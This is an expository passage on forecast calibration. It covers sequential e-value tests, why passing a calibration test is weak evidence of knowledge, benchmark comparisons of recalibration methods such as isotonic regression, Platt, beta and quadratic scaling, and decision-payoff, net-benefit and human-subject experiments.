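Weather services and electricity traders receive outcomes every day and want to notice a fault early. An ordinary test assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so if someone repeats a 5% test every day and stops at the first rejection, the chance of a false alarm rises far above 5%. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that waiting until the end of the year is also risky, because if the forecasts are too high for six months and too low for the next six, the PIT values for the whole year may look uniform.

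Arnold and colleagues instead use e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. An e-value works like the payout of a fair bet against calibration. A forecaster who suspects that the distributions are too narrow can choose a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.5 when the PIT value is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and by 0.5 otherwise. If the forecasts are calibrated, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. The forecaster starts with a stake of 1 and reinvests everything each day. The probability that the stake of a calibrated forecast ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the forecaster can reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the stake reaches 20.

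If 75% of the PIT values actually fall in the outer ranges, this takes about 23 forecasts. The bet can change daily in response to earlier outcomes, so the forecaster doesn't have to know the fault in advance, but a badly chosen bet detects it slowly. The simple product works for forecasts one step ahead, but forecasts several days ahead need a modified version because their errors overlap in time.

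Gupta and colleagues give a similar tool for yes-or-no events. Their confidence intervals for the true frequencies in a fixed set of bins hold at every moment of a data stream and are only slightly wider than those for a fixed sample size.

### Individual features and fixed groups

Feature-conditional calibration requires the forecast to equal the true probability for every combination of features. If no two patients have exactly the same features, each patient's true risk might be 0 or 1 under a hidden rule, and no sample could rule this out. The result of Gupta and colleagues therefore applies here too, and confidence intervals for individual risks can't become narrow without further assumptions. One such assumption is that similar patients have similar risks, but the data can't fully verify it.

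A fixed list of groups avoids the problem because each group contains many cases. For B groups that don't overlap, Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the observed frequency in every group differs from the true one by at most

√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N,

where N is the number of cases in the group and V is the variance of their labels. With ten groups of 1,000 cases each, 95% confidence and frequencies near one half, the margin is about 0.076. With 100 groups of 1,000 cases it is only about 0.092, so most of the cost of adding groups comes from finding enough cases for each. Someone has to choose the groups before looking at the labels, and the test reveals nothing about differences within them.

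These guarantees also require the test cases to come from the population the model will serve. Gupta and colleagues show how to reweight the cases if only the mix of features differs and the size of the difference is known. Reweighting doesn't help if the relation between features and outcomes has changed.

### Passing a test without knowledge

Passing even a sound calibration test is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything. The base-rate forecaster shows this, and a stronger result holds for sequential forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of the weather can randomize forecasts in a way that makes them calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

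Randomness is necessary because an opponent who could predict the forecasts could make them miscalibrated. If it rained only when the forecast was below 0.5, and always then, no deterministic rule would be calibrated. One successful strategy uses past errors. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on less than 50% of the days with a forecast of 0.5. The forecaster then picks one of these two values at random, with probabilities that depend on the past errors. Whatever happens next, the accumulated errors tend to stay small compared with the number of days.

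In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) explain that the same weakness affects every prequential test, meaning one that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually issued. They construct a test that avoids it by requiring the forecaster to announce a complete theory in advance, which gives a probability after every possible history. A true theory passes with probability 1, while every random strategy is certain to fail on some sequences of outcomes. But for any finite list of ways the data might arise, an ignorant forecaster can still choose a strategy that is very likely to pass under all of them.

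Comparing forecasters is a more practical safeguard. Strähl and Ziegel cite a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that an uninformed forecaster is unlikely to pass when an informed one is present. Proper scores help similarly because they reward forecasts that separate rainy days from dry ones. The table lists what each notion of calibration allows, assuming independent test cases from the relevant population.

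| Notion | Testable without assumptions? | Test or substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Low ECE, few distinct forecasts | Yes | Compare forecast and frequency at each value |
| Low ECE, continuous forecasts | No | RankECE, if the calibration error varies smoothly |
| Perfect calibration | Can be rejected but not confirmed | RankECE test, or simulated cutoff error |
| True distance from calibration | Only roughly | Smooth calibration error |
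| Low cutoff calibration error | Yes | Largest difference between running totals of errors |
| Low CDL, exact best response | No | SCDL, if users round the forecasts |
| PIT calibration | Yes | Test of uniformity, or e-values for a data stream |
| Marginal calibration | Yes | Compare average forecast with observed shares |
| Threshold calibration | Yes, by cutoff error | Cutoff error of F(t) at each threshold t |
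| Auto-calibration | No, unless there are few distinct forecasts | Tests of weaker notions, which can only refute it |
| Feature-conditional calibration | No | None without assumptions about similar cases |
| Calibration on a fixed list of groups | Yes, for average bias | Confidence interval for each group |

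## Benchmark experiments comparing recalibration methods

Whether isotonic regression or a simple curve such as Platt scaling works better in practice depends on how real models are miscalibrated and how many held-out labels there are. Theory alone doesn't settle this, so researchers have compared the methods by recalibrating many models on many datasets.

### The comparisons of 2005 and 2017

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression for ten kinds of model on eight yes-or-no problems. They trained each model on 4,000 cases and recalibrated it on 1,000 others.

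Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and support vector machines rarely gave forecasts near 0 or 1, so their calibration curves were S-shaped. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression both corrected these models well. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, pushed its forecasts too far towards 0 and 1, and isotonic regression corrected it better than Platt scaling did. Neural networks, bagged trees and logistic regression were already well calibrated, and recalibration may have hurt the neural networks slightly.

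Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also varied the number of held-out labels. When labels were scarce, isotonic regression overfitted and did worse than Platt scaling. After recalibration, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities, although boosted trees and support vector machines had been among the worst calibrated.

Their finding about neural networks did not extend to newer networks, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported were badly calibrated. The paper found temperature scaling "surprisingly effective" at correcting them. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) still describes temperature scaling as a preferred method because of its consistently strong results on top-class ECE. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Filho and Flach, 2017) reported better results than Platt scaling's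 logistic curve for naive Bayes and AdaBoost.

Many more methods followed, but researchers usually tested them on a few datasets and with different versions of ECE. Berta and colleagues complain that two papers evaluating the same method can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

### CalArena and its metric

*CalArena*, published in May 2026, is an attempt to fix this with one large set of experiments. For yes-or-no events, it has three parts:

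- **Classical tabular models:** 832 experiments, which pair 104 datasets with eight models such as logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees.
- **Advanced tabular models:** 314 experiments on 30 datasets with 11 newer models, including foundation models that were pre-trained on many other tables.
- **Image models:** 13 experiments on three datasets, two of them medical.

Another 632 experiments involve several classes. In each experiment, Berta and colleagues fit every correction to the same held-out forecasts and labels and judge it on the same test cases. The yes-or-no experiments compare the uncorrected model and 19 corrections, including binning methods, isotonic regression and its variants, logistic curves, splines and small boosted-tree models.

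The main metric is post-hoc improvement, the amount by which a correction g lowers the average of a proper score ℓ:

Φ(g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − E[ℓ(g(f(X)), Y)].

Since recalibration can't reduce the refinement loss, Φ is the fall in calibration loss minus any rise in refinement loss.

ECE ignores that second part. In the earlier rain example, the right correction and a constant forecast of 0.5 have the same ECE, but under the Brier score Φ is 0.04 for the correction and −0.05 for the constant forecast. Φ is also easier to estimate than ECE because it is an average over test cases and needs no bins. But it doesn't measure how much miscalibration remains, so a value near zero could mean that the model was already calibrated or that the correction failed.

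On the benchmark's classical tabular models, histogram binning with equally many cases per bin has the best average improvement in ECE of all 20 entries but the worst average improvement in Brier score.

### Results for yes-or-no events

Berta and colleagues rank the methods mainly by win rate, the share of the other entries that a method beats in an experiment, averaged over experiments. Across the three parts, quadratic scaling comes first by Brier score, followed by Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration. All three pass a simple function of the model's log-odds or log-probabilities through the logistic curve. Quadratic scaling, the newest of them, adds a squared term to Platt scaling:

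g(p) = σ(γz² + αz + β), where z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Quadratic scaling has the right shape if the log-odds of positive and negative cases are normally distributed with different variances, whereas Platt scaling assumes equal variances. A parabola has a turning point, so quadratic scaling can reverse the model's ranking at one end of the scale.

Spline calibration ranks fourth. It fits a flexible, smooth curve and penalises curvature to keep the curve from following chance patterns in the labels. Its success suggests that flexible corrections can compete if they are constrained. A test with CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, supports this. CatBoost was mediocre as a correction for the classical tabular models when used with its standard settings. It improved when Berta and colleagues made its trees shallower, and also when they required its output to increase with the original forecast.

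The next table gives ranks by average improvement instead of win rate. Each cell lists the ranks for classical tabular, advanced tabular and image models, in that order, where 1 is the best of 20.

| Correction | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 1, 1, 4 | 6, 1, 12 | 13, 7, 12 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 6, 2, 2 | 9, 3, 10 | 17, 11, 13 |
| Beta calibration | 4, 3, 6 | 8, 2, 6 | 12, 8, 6 |
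| Spline calibration | 2, 5, 9 | 13, 4, 15 | 11, 13, 14 |
| Venn–Abers | 9, 9, 1 | 4, 7, 1 | 7, 6, 9 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 5, 6, 13 | 19, 19, 20 | 10, 10, 18 |
| Isotonic regression | 12, 10, 8 | 20, 18, 18 | 5, 5, 11 |
| Temperature scaling | 11, 11, 12 | 7, 8, 9 | 18, 16, 17 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | 20, 20, 14 | 18, 20, 19 | 1, 3, 15 |
| No correction | 18, 17, 20 | 16, 17, 17 | 20, 20, 20 |

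Isotonic regression ranks in the middle by Brier score, near the bottom by log loss and fairly high by ECE. Someone choosing by ECE alone would have preferred it to all four leading methods on both tabular parts of the benchmark.

Isotonic regression gave a worse average log loss than no correction in all three parts, raising it by 0.16 on the classical tabular models, 0.03 on the advanced ones and 0.23 on the image models. The obvious cause is forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log loss when wrong. The reported averages are finite, so the software presumably moved these forecasts slightly inward before taking logarithms. If it moved them by one part in ten million, each wrong one would have a loss of about 16, and such errors in 1% of cases would be enough to raise the average by 0.16. The size of the penalty therefore depends partly on a software setting, but a wrong forecast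 of 0 would still have misled anyone who relied on it.

Venn–Abers prediction largely avoids this problem because its combined forecast can never be exactly 0 or 1. It ranks fourth, seventh and first by log loss in the three parts, and it ranks better than ordinary isotonic regression by Brier score in all of them.

Centred isotonic regression, the piecewise-linear variant, improves the Brier score by 0.0030 on classical tabular models, compared with 0.0023 for the ordinary version. On the advanced models, the improvements are 0.0021 and 0.0015. Berta and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that smooth corrections work better than steps. On the image models, however, the ordinary version improves the score by 0.030 and the centred one by only 0.026, although 13 experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion. Linear interpolation between the blocks doesn't help with log loss, because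 the ends of the curve can still be at 0 and 1.

*CalArena* also reports the Kuiper metric, the sample estimate of cutoff calibration error. Isotonic regression ranks only 16th, 13th and 9th on this metric, despite having a theoretical guarantee for the error. These ranks don't contradict the guarantee, which is very loose at ordinary sample sizes. The centred version ranks second and fourth on the tabular parts, even though its curve passes through the same blocks. Part of the gap may come from ties, because the metric uses running totals that depend on the arbitrary order of tied cases.

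### Small gains, and the number of labels

On the classical tabular models, the best average improvement in Brier score was 0.0036, with a 95% margin of 0.0039. The highest win rate was about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncorrected models. Recalibration made little difference to a typical model in this group, and the average gain probably comes mostly from a minority of badly calibrated models.

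The leading methods did better on the advanced tabular models, with win rates above 0.7, but the gains were still small. Recalibration clearly helped on images, where the uncorrected models had a win rate below 0.2 and the best average gain in Brier score was 0.035, about ten times as large as on the classical tabular models.

A rough calculation shows why binning can do harm when the possible gain is small. Suppose a correction estimates the frequency of the event in each of k bins from n labels in total. A bin with a share P of the cases has about nP labels, so the squared error of its estimate averages at most 1/(4nP). Weighting each bin by P and adding them up gives a Brier cost of at most

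k / (4n).

With ten bins and 1,000 labels, this bound is 0.0025, which would cancel most of an available gain of 0.0036. For a logistic curve with two parameters, k = 2 and the bound is roughly 0.0005.

The calculation also suggests how many labels a flexible correction needs to be worthwhile. If the best logistic curve leaves a calibration loss of 0.001, a correction with ten freely estimated values does better than the curve only above about 2,000 labels. If the curve fits badly and leaves a loss of 0.02, about 100 labels are enough. This agrees with the 2005 finding that isotonic regression does worse when labels are scarce, but it also means that there is no fixed sample size above which isotonic regression becomes the better method. *CalArena* doesn't break down its results by the number of held-out labels, so it can't show where the change usually happens.

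When a model labels every pixel of an image, a few images can supply many labels. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* obtains tight guarantees for histogram binning from only 50 images, after allowing for the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have the same label.

### Results for several classes

Most corrections for yes-or-no events extend to several classes by treating each class as a separate event and then rescaling the corrected probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling can undo some of the correction. For example, corrected probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 add up to 1.2, so rescaling changes the first to 0.5. The method in the 2025 paper on isotonic techniques accounts for rescaling when fitting, but Berta and colleagues found no code for the method and left it out.

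Other methods correct all the classes together. Temperature scaling divides every log-probability by the same number. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift, and matrix scaling lets the corrected probability of each class depend on the log-probabilities of all the others. Matrix scaling has K(K + 1) parameters for K classes, or 10,100 for 100 classes. Structured matrix scaling has the same parameters but penalises large values, and the strength of the penalty depends on the number of classes and the number of held-out labels.

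The table shows the average improvement in Brier score. A negative number means the correction made forecasts worse. The last column is for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Some methods were too slow to run on it.

| Correction | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.0063 | 0.0002 | 0.052 | – |
| Vector scaling | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.048 | 0.0000 |
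| Splines, class by class | 0.0052 | 0.0003 | 0.044 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0041 | −0.0002 | 0.041 | 0.0032 |
| Isotonic regression, class by class | 0.0045 | −0.0006 | 0.042 | −0.0146 |
| Matrix scaling without penalties | −0.0004 | −0.0006 | −0.101 | – |

Structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate, close to 0.95 on the images. The same model without penalties did worst there, so the method's success depends on the penalties. Class-by-class splines did slightly better than structured matrix scaling on datasets with three classes but fell behind when Berta and colleagues included datasets with more classes.

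With 1,000 classes, class-by-class isotonic regression lowers accuracy by a percentage point and raises log loss by 4.6. A held-out set of 25,000 images would contain only about 25 examples of each class, which makes unjustified forecasts of 0 likely. The best method on ImageNet was a weighted average of the original forecast, the temperature-scaled forecast and equal probabilities for all classes. The 2017 recommendation of temperature scaling therefore still looks sensible for image models with very many classes, but less so elsewhere.

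### The January 2026 study

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five corrections on 21 models and 30 yes-or-no tabular tasks. The tasks come from the same collection as the advanced tabular part of *CalArena*, so the two studies aren't independent. But the models are more varied than those in *CalArena* and include weak ones such as naive Bayes.

| Correction | Average change in log loss | Share of runs with lower log loss | Average change in Brier score |
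|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | A smaller reduction |
| Isotonic regression | A slight increase | Not given | −3.7% |

The fifth method, Pearsonify, which derives its forecasts from prediction intervals, raised log loss markedly. The effects of recalibration differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Recalibration usually helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple classical method, but it seldom lowered the log loss of three of the strongest models, TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine.

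Manokhin and Grønhaug's study also illustrates the weakness of ECE. It included a forecaster that always predicts the base rate, and this forecaster had the best average rank of all 21 uncorrected models on a calibration index derived from ECE.

In both studies, beta calibration is a good choice, isotonic regression improves the Brier score on average but worsens log loss, and strong tabular models gain little from recalibration. The results differ for Venn–Abers prediction, which ranks first on both scores in the January study but ninth by Brier score on the tabular parts of *CalArena*. The wider range of models may explain this difference, since Venn–Abers had fewer extreme failures and average percentage changes are sensitive to extremes.

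Studies may disagree about Platt scaling mostly because they define it differently. In Berta and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling is among the best methods when applied to the log-odds, but it ranks 13th, 14th and 16th by Brier score when applied directly to probabilities. Manokhin and Grønhaug describe applying the method to the model's raw scores, which are probabilities for many of their models.

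The studies also measure different effects. *CalArena* corrects a frozen model, so any change is due to the correction. In the January study, the recalibrated models were trained on less data than the uncorrected ones, because some was held out for recalibration. Its results therefore combine the benefit of recalibrating with the loss from training on fewer cases. One sign of this is that beta calibration raised the AUC by 0.06% on average, although an increasing curve can't change a model's ranking of cases. Someone with a fixed supply of labels needs to know the combined effect, but the study doesn't report the size of the held-out sets and includes no significance tests.

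### What such benchmarks can and cannot show

These benchmarks are good evidence about which method to try first, but the best method can differ on a particular dataset. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) recalibrated five models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company, and isotonic regression worked best for four of them. Temperature scaling failed on tree models trained with class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count more.

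Class weights can cause an error that temperature scaling cannot correct. If the rarer class has a weight of 3, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly triples that class's odds, so a case with a true probability of 0.25 gets a forecast of 0.5. Temperature scaling leaves a forecast of 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling on the log-odds could correct the error exactly by subtracting ln 3.

Berta and colleagues used fixed settings for every method, and tuning might change the rankings, especially for methods with adjustable penalties. The held-out labels had also been used to choose the tabular models' settings, so they were not fully independent of those models. In both studies, the test cases come from the same datasets as the held-out labels, so the rankings don't show which correction would work best if, for example, a hospital's patients changed after recalibration.

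Neither study measures payoffs directly, but a proper score combines losses across many possible decisions. If users lose t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss, with thresholds t spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Brier score is exactly twice their average loss, so an improvement of 0.0036 reduces that loss by 0.0018 per case. Log loss also adds up losses across thresholds, but gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1. The difference between isotonic regression's Brier and log-loss ranks should therefore mainly concern people with extreme thresholds, such as someone screening for a rare but deadly disease. The order of the methods may differ for a particular user, and in experiments that measured the payoffs of decisions about hate speech, isotonic regression did best.

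Neither study covers language models. According to Berta and colleagues, only a few of the methods could be applied to a model that predicts the next word, because it chooses among so many possibilities.

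## Experiments that measure the quality of decisions

The Brier score averages losses over all possible decision thresholds, so a good score doesn't show how well a user with one particular threshold would do. Some experiments instead fix the payoffs of a decision and measure what the user earns.

### The hate-speech experiments

Perez-Lebel and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2025 for a social network that has to decide which posts to treat as hate speech. Missing hate speech damages the network's reputation, while wrongly flagging a harmless post makes it lose content and users. They ran six pretrained language classifiers on 14 datasets. Each classifier outputs the probability that a text is hate speech. Two of the classifiers were designed for Portuguese and Tamil, but the datasets are mostly in English, so some of the forecasts were probably poor.

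In the experiments, the platform earns 1 for leaving a harmless post alone, 1/t − 1 for flagging hate speech, and nothing for a mistake. With these payoffs, the platform does best on average by flagging a post when the probability that it is hate speech exceeds t. If t = 0.1, flagging hate speech earns 9. The study used 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, which gives 924 combinations of model, dataset and threshold. These are far from independent, because each pairing of model and dataset appears 11 times and some datasets combine others.

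Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared nine corrections. Five of them change only the forecast:

- isotonic regression
- Platt scaling
- histogram binning
- scaling-binning, which fits a logistic curve and then bins its output
- Meta-Cal, a more elaborate method from 2021

The other four also use the model's internal representation of the text. Fine-tuning fits a new last layer. Two versions of stacking train either a random forest or boosted trees on the representation and the original forecast. The fourth method divides the texts into regions and recalibrates within each, as described earlier. The researchers fitted each correction on one part of a dataset and measured the payoff on another.

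They also estimated in advance how much the platform would gain from recalibrating. They sorted the forecasts into 15 bins of equal size, estimated the true frequency c in each, and averaged (A + B) · |c − t| over all cases, counting bins as zero where c and the forecast fall on the same side of t. The estimates accounted for 88% of the variation in the actual gains from isotonic regression (r² = 0.88). ECE and three related measures correlated very poorly with the gains from all five recalibration methods.

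The experiment's design produces part of this contrast. A model has only one ECE on each dataset, so ECE can't explain differences between the 11 thresholds. The scale of the payoffs also changes with the threshold, because A + B equals 1/t. The same distance between c and t therefore causes a loss about 100 times as large at a threshold of 0.01 as at 0.99. The regret estimate uses both the threshold and the payoffs. The result is useful to someone who knows their threshold, because they can estimate the gain using the same labels they would need for ECE. It is weaker evidence on whether ECE is a good guide for someone who has to choose a model before knowing who will use it.

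Isotonic regression gave higher payoffs than the other four recalibration methods and was at least ten times as fast. Fine-tuning and stacking gained more, because they can also reduce the grouping loss. The estimated grouping regret accounted for about half of the variation in this extra gain, while ECE, the Brier score and AUC each accounted for at most a tenth. Fine-tuning usually gained more than estimated, which is expected if the estimate detects only part of the grouping loss. The sum of the two regret estimates predicted the total gain from fine-tuning with an r² of 0.83.

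These larger gains took much more computing. Stacked boosted trees needed about ten million times as much processor time as isotonic regression. Recalibrating by region took less processor time than the stacked trees but gained less. On average, the extra gains were largest for thresholds around 0.5.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that the gains from recalibration soon reach a limit and that more advanced methods of recalibration often don't improve decisions. The evidence for this limit is good, since the methods that use the text did better on the same data. There is weaker evidence that isotonic regression is the best way to reach the limit, because the study left out several strong competing methods.

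### Why isotonic regression ranks higher here than in *CalArena*

In the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, isotonic regression ranks only 12th, 10th and 8th out of 20 by Brier score. The choice of methods it was compared with probably explains most of the disagreement with the hate-speech study. The table gives the average improvement in Brier score in the benchmark and shows which methods were also in the hate-speech study.

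| Correction | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Images | In the hate-speech study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.032 | No |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.034 | No |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.030 | Yes |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.011 | Yes |
| Scaling-binning | −0.0032 | −0.0025 | 0.028 | Yes |
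| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | 0.026 | Yes |

Isotonic regression beats all three rivals that the studies share, in every part of the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't include Meta-Cal. The hate-speech study used scikit-learn's standard version of Platt scaling, apparently on the probabilities themselves, which is the weaker form. The differences are small compared with their 95% margins, which are about 0.004 to 0.005 on the tabular parts, so the order of any two methods is uncertain. But the shared comparisons don't contradict the hate-speech results.

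Measuring payoffs instead of the Brier score seems to matter less. The benchmark also reports accuracy, which is the payoff of a user with a threshold of 0.5 who earns 1 for each correct decision. Isotonic regression ranks 12th, 9th and 7th by accuracy, almost the same as its ranks by Brier score. On the tabular parts, it raises or lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

That check covers only one threshold, whereas eight of the eleven thresholds in the hate-speech study are at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Isotonic regression's poor log loss need not lead to poor decisions at such extreme thresholds. A user with a threshold of 0.01 takes the same action whether the forecast is 0 or 0.005, so an unjustified forecast of 0 does no extra harm.

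The data may also have favoured a flexible correction such as isotonic regression. A classifier applied to unfamiliar text, sometimes in another language, could have a calibration curve that no logistic curve fits well. The labels used for recalibration came from the same dataset as the test cases, so the shift harmed the original forecasts without making the corrections out of date. Large errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because the benchmark's image models also had them, and Platt scaling on the log-odds still did slightly better on those models than isotonic regression.

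Neither study ran the obvious test, which is to apply quadratic scaling, beta calibration and Platt scaling on the log-odds to the hate-speech data with the same payoffs. For now, the hate-speech results are a good reason to prefer isotonic regression to binning, but not to these smooth curves.

### Simulations of calibration measures against loss

With real data, nobody knows exactly how much of a user's loss was avoidable. Simulations solve this problem because the researcher chooses the true probabilities. Rossellini and colleagues (2025) drew a single feature x evenly between 0 and 1 and set the chance of the event to

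q(x) = α(1 − 2x)² + (1 − α)x.

The chance rises steadily with x when α is 0, but is high at both ends and zero in the middle when α is 1. Each of 100 runs used a randomly chosen α and a logistic regression fitted to 500 sampled cases. The regression's forecasts can only rise or only fall with x, so it fits worse as α increases. The user had a threshold of 0.35, with a loss of 0.35 for a false alarm and 0.65 for a miss.

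They then compared three calibration measures with the avoidable loss, which is how much the best possible correction to the forecasts would reduce the user's loss. Runs with a low ECE or a low cutoff calibration error tended to have a low avoidable loss. The relation between distance from calibration and avoidable loss was noisy and sometimes negligible.

The case α = 1 shows why. The event happens a third of the time and its probability has no overall trend in x, so the logistic regression forecasts about 1/3 everywhere, with a slight slope due to chance. Changing every forecast to exactly 1/3 would make the model calibrated, so its distance from calibration is tiny. But if all the forecasts are just below 0.35, the user never acts, even at the two ends, where the event is likely. Because of the slight slope, each forecast identifies x, and the best correction would use this to cut the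 average loss from 0.22 to 0.10. A non-decreasing correction could achieve only half of that reduction, by having the user act at one end.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* repeated the experiment in May 2026 with 200 random values of α and added a second model, which replaces each forecast f with 1 − f. For the original forecasts, ECE, cutoff calibration error and the paper's own measure, SCDL, were highly correlated with the avoidable loss, but smooth calibration error was not. For the reversed forecasts, ECE remained highly correlated and SCDL moderately so, while cutoff calibration error was no longer correlated.

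Working out the extreme cases from the formula shows how this happens. The figures for α = 1 are based on the assumption that the forecasts have a very slight slope.

| Forecast | α | Avoidable loss | Cutoff calibration error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Original | 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

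For the original forecasts, all three quantities are higher at α = 1 than at α = 0. For the reversed ones, the avoidable loss and ECE are lower at α = 1, but cutoff calibration error is higher. The guarantee covers non-decreasing corrections, and the best correction for a reversed forecast isn't one. In the simulations, cutoff calibration error was still an upper bound on the avoidable loss. A low value would therefore have ruled out a large avoidable loss, but a higher value didn't mean that the user was losing more.

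The reversed model is a rather artificial test. When α is low, it ranks the cases backwards, which anyone with held-out labels would notice from an AUC below 0.5. A model that misses a U-shaped risk is a more realistic test, and cutoff calibration error did well on it.

ECE's good performance in the 2025 simulation also depends on knowing the true probabilities. When the 2026 paper estimated the ECE of the original forecasts from 1,000 cases with ten bins, the estimate for α = 1 averaged 0.064, about a quarter of the value in the table. Nearly all the forecasts fall into one or two bins, where the errors cancel. At three of the four values of α tested, the estimates of SCDL varied less between samples than those of the other measures.

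Both simulations use one feature, one type of model and one threshold. They show that a measure can fail to track a user's losses, but the correlations could be quite different for a user with another threshold.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers often judge a risk model by its net benefit, which puts true and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t).

Of n patients, TP are treated and would have had the event, and FP are treated but would not have had it. The weight t/(1 − t) is the harm of one false positive relative to the benefit of one true positive. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0.

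*A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* gives each false alarm a weight of 0.09, so one true alarm offsets about 11 false ones. This weight corresponds to a threshold of about 8%. If a model flagged 50 out of 1,000 patients and 8 of them went on to have an emergency, its net benefit at this weight would be 8 − 0.09 · 42, or about 4.2 per 1,000 patients, which is equivalent to finding 4.2 emergencies with no false alarms.

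Net benefit contains the same information as the losses used earlier. If a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, then

net benefit = event rate − average loss / (1 − t).

The rain user with a threshold of 0.3 had an average loss of 0.15 before recalibration and 0.10 after it. Their net benefit therefore rose from 0.29 to 0.36.

Miscalibration can also make a model worse than no model. Suppose every patient has a true risk of 10%, a model forecasts 30%, and treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 20%. A doctor who follows the model treats everyone, and the net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9 · 0.25 = −0.125, compared with 0 for treating no one.

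In 2015, Van Calster and Vickers used simulated data to show that miscalibration can lower the net benefit of treatment policies. According to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, they noted that this was expected because net benefit is a proper score. But it isn't strictly proper, since an error that leaves the forecast on the same side of the threshold doesn't change the net benefit.

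The same paper proves a more precise result for risk scores that rise with the true event rate. Such a score has the highest net benefit of all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at the treatment threshold t. If patients with a score of t have a true risk of t, then every patient who scores above t has a true risk above t and every patient who scores below t has a true risk below t, even if the other forecasts are wrong.

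In the hate-speech experiments, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that miscalibration was less likely to reduce payoffs when the threshold was close to the overall event rate, and they note that Van Calster and Vickers had observed something similar. A likely reason is that many models are too confident or too cautious but roughly right on average. Their calibration curves then cross the diagonal near the event rate, so forecasts close to that rate are the best calibrated. In the rain example, the event rate is 0.5 and miscalibration causes no loss at a threshold of 0.5. This reasoning does not apply to a model whose forecasts are all too high.

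Miscalibration may affect comparisons between models less than it affects the net benefits themselves. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* used data from several cohorts. Predictions were poorly calibrated in some of them because the risks were based on the region instead of the cohort. The poor calibration lowered the net benefits but had little effect on the differences between models with similar miscalibration. A hospital could therefore pick the better of two such models before recalibrating, but it shouldn't rely on the net benefit it calculates for either.

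### People who see calibrated forecasts

All these experiments assume that the user acts exactly when the forecast exceeds the threshold. Real people may give the forecast too much or too little weight, and they often have information of their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with an online card game.

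In each of 24 rounds, the game picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards and showed the player 21 cards from the pile. The player guessed the colour of the picked card and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Each correct final guess earned a point, worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

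The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. Its confidence was always a multiple of 1/13, and for each value there were two equally common piles, one with more red cards than the AI's confidence implied and one with fewer. A player who followed the AI would have been right 73% of the time on average.

The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence fitted together with the player's own. They measured this by the maximum alignment error, the largest drop in the true probability of red when the AI's confidence and the player's confidence each rise or stay the same. A large drop means that a sensible player, who leans towards red when either number is higher, will sometimes be led astray. Three groups of about 100 people played with the same AI but saw different samples of cards:

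| Cards shown to the player | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI's confidence | 0.20 |
| Biased towards it, with a multicalibrated AI | 0.12 |

In the third group, the bias skewed the player's sample in the same direction as the AI's error. If 60% of the pile was red and the AI's confidence was lower than that, the player would typically see only about 7 red cards out of 21, which wrongly suggested that most of the pile was black.

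The main outcome was how often players ended with the best guess, the colour that made up most of the pile. This is fairer than counting correct guesses, because red is the best guess for a pile that is 70% red even when the card is black. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* similarly argues that a doctor can be right to act on the most likely diagnosis even if the patient has something else.

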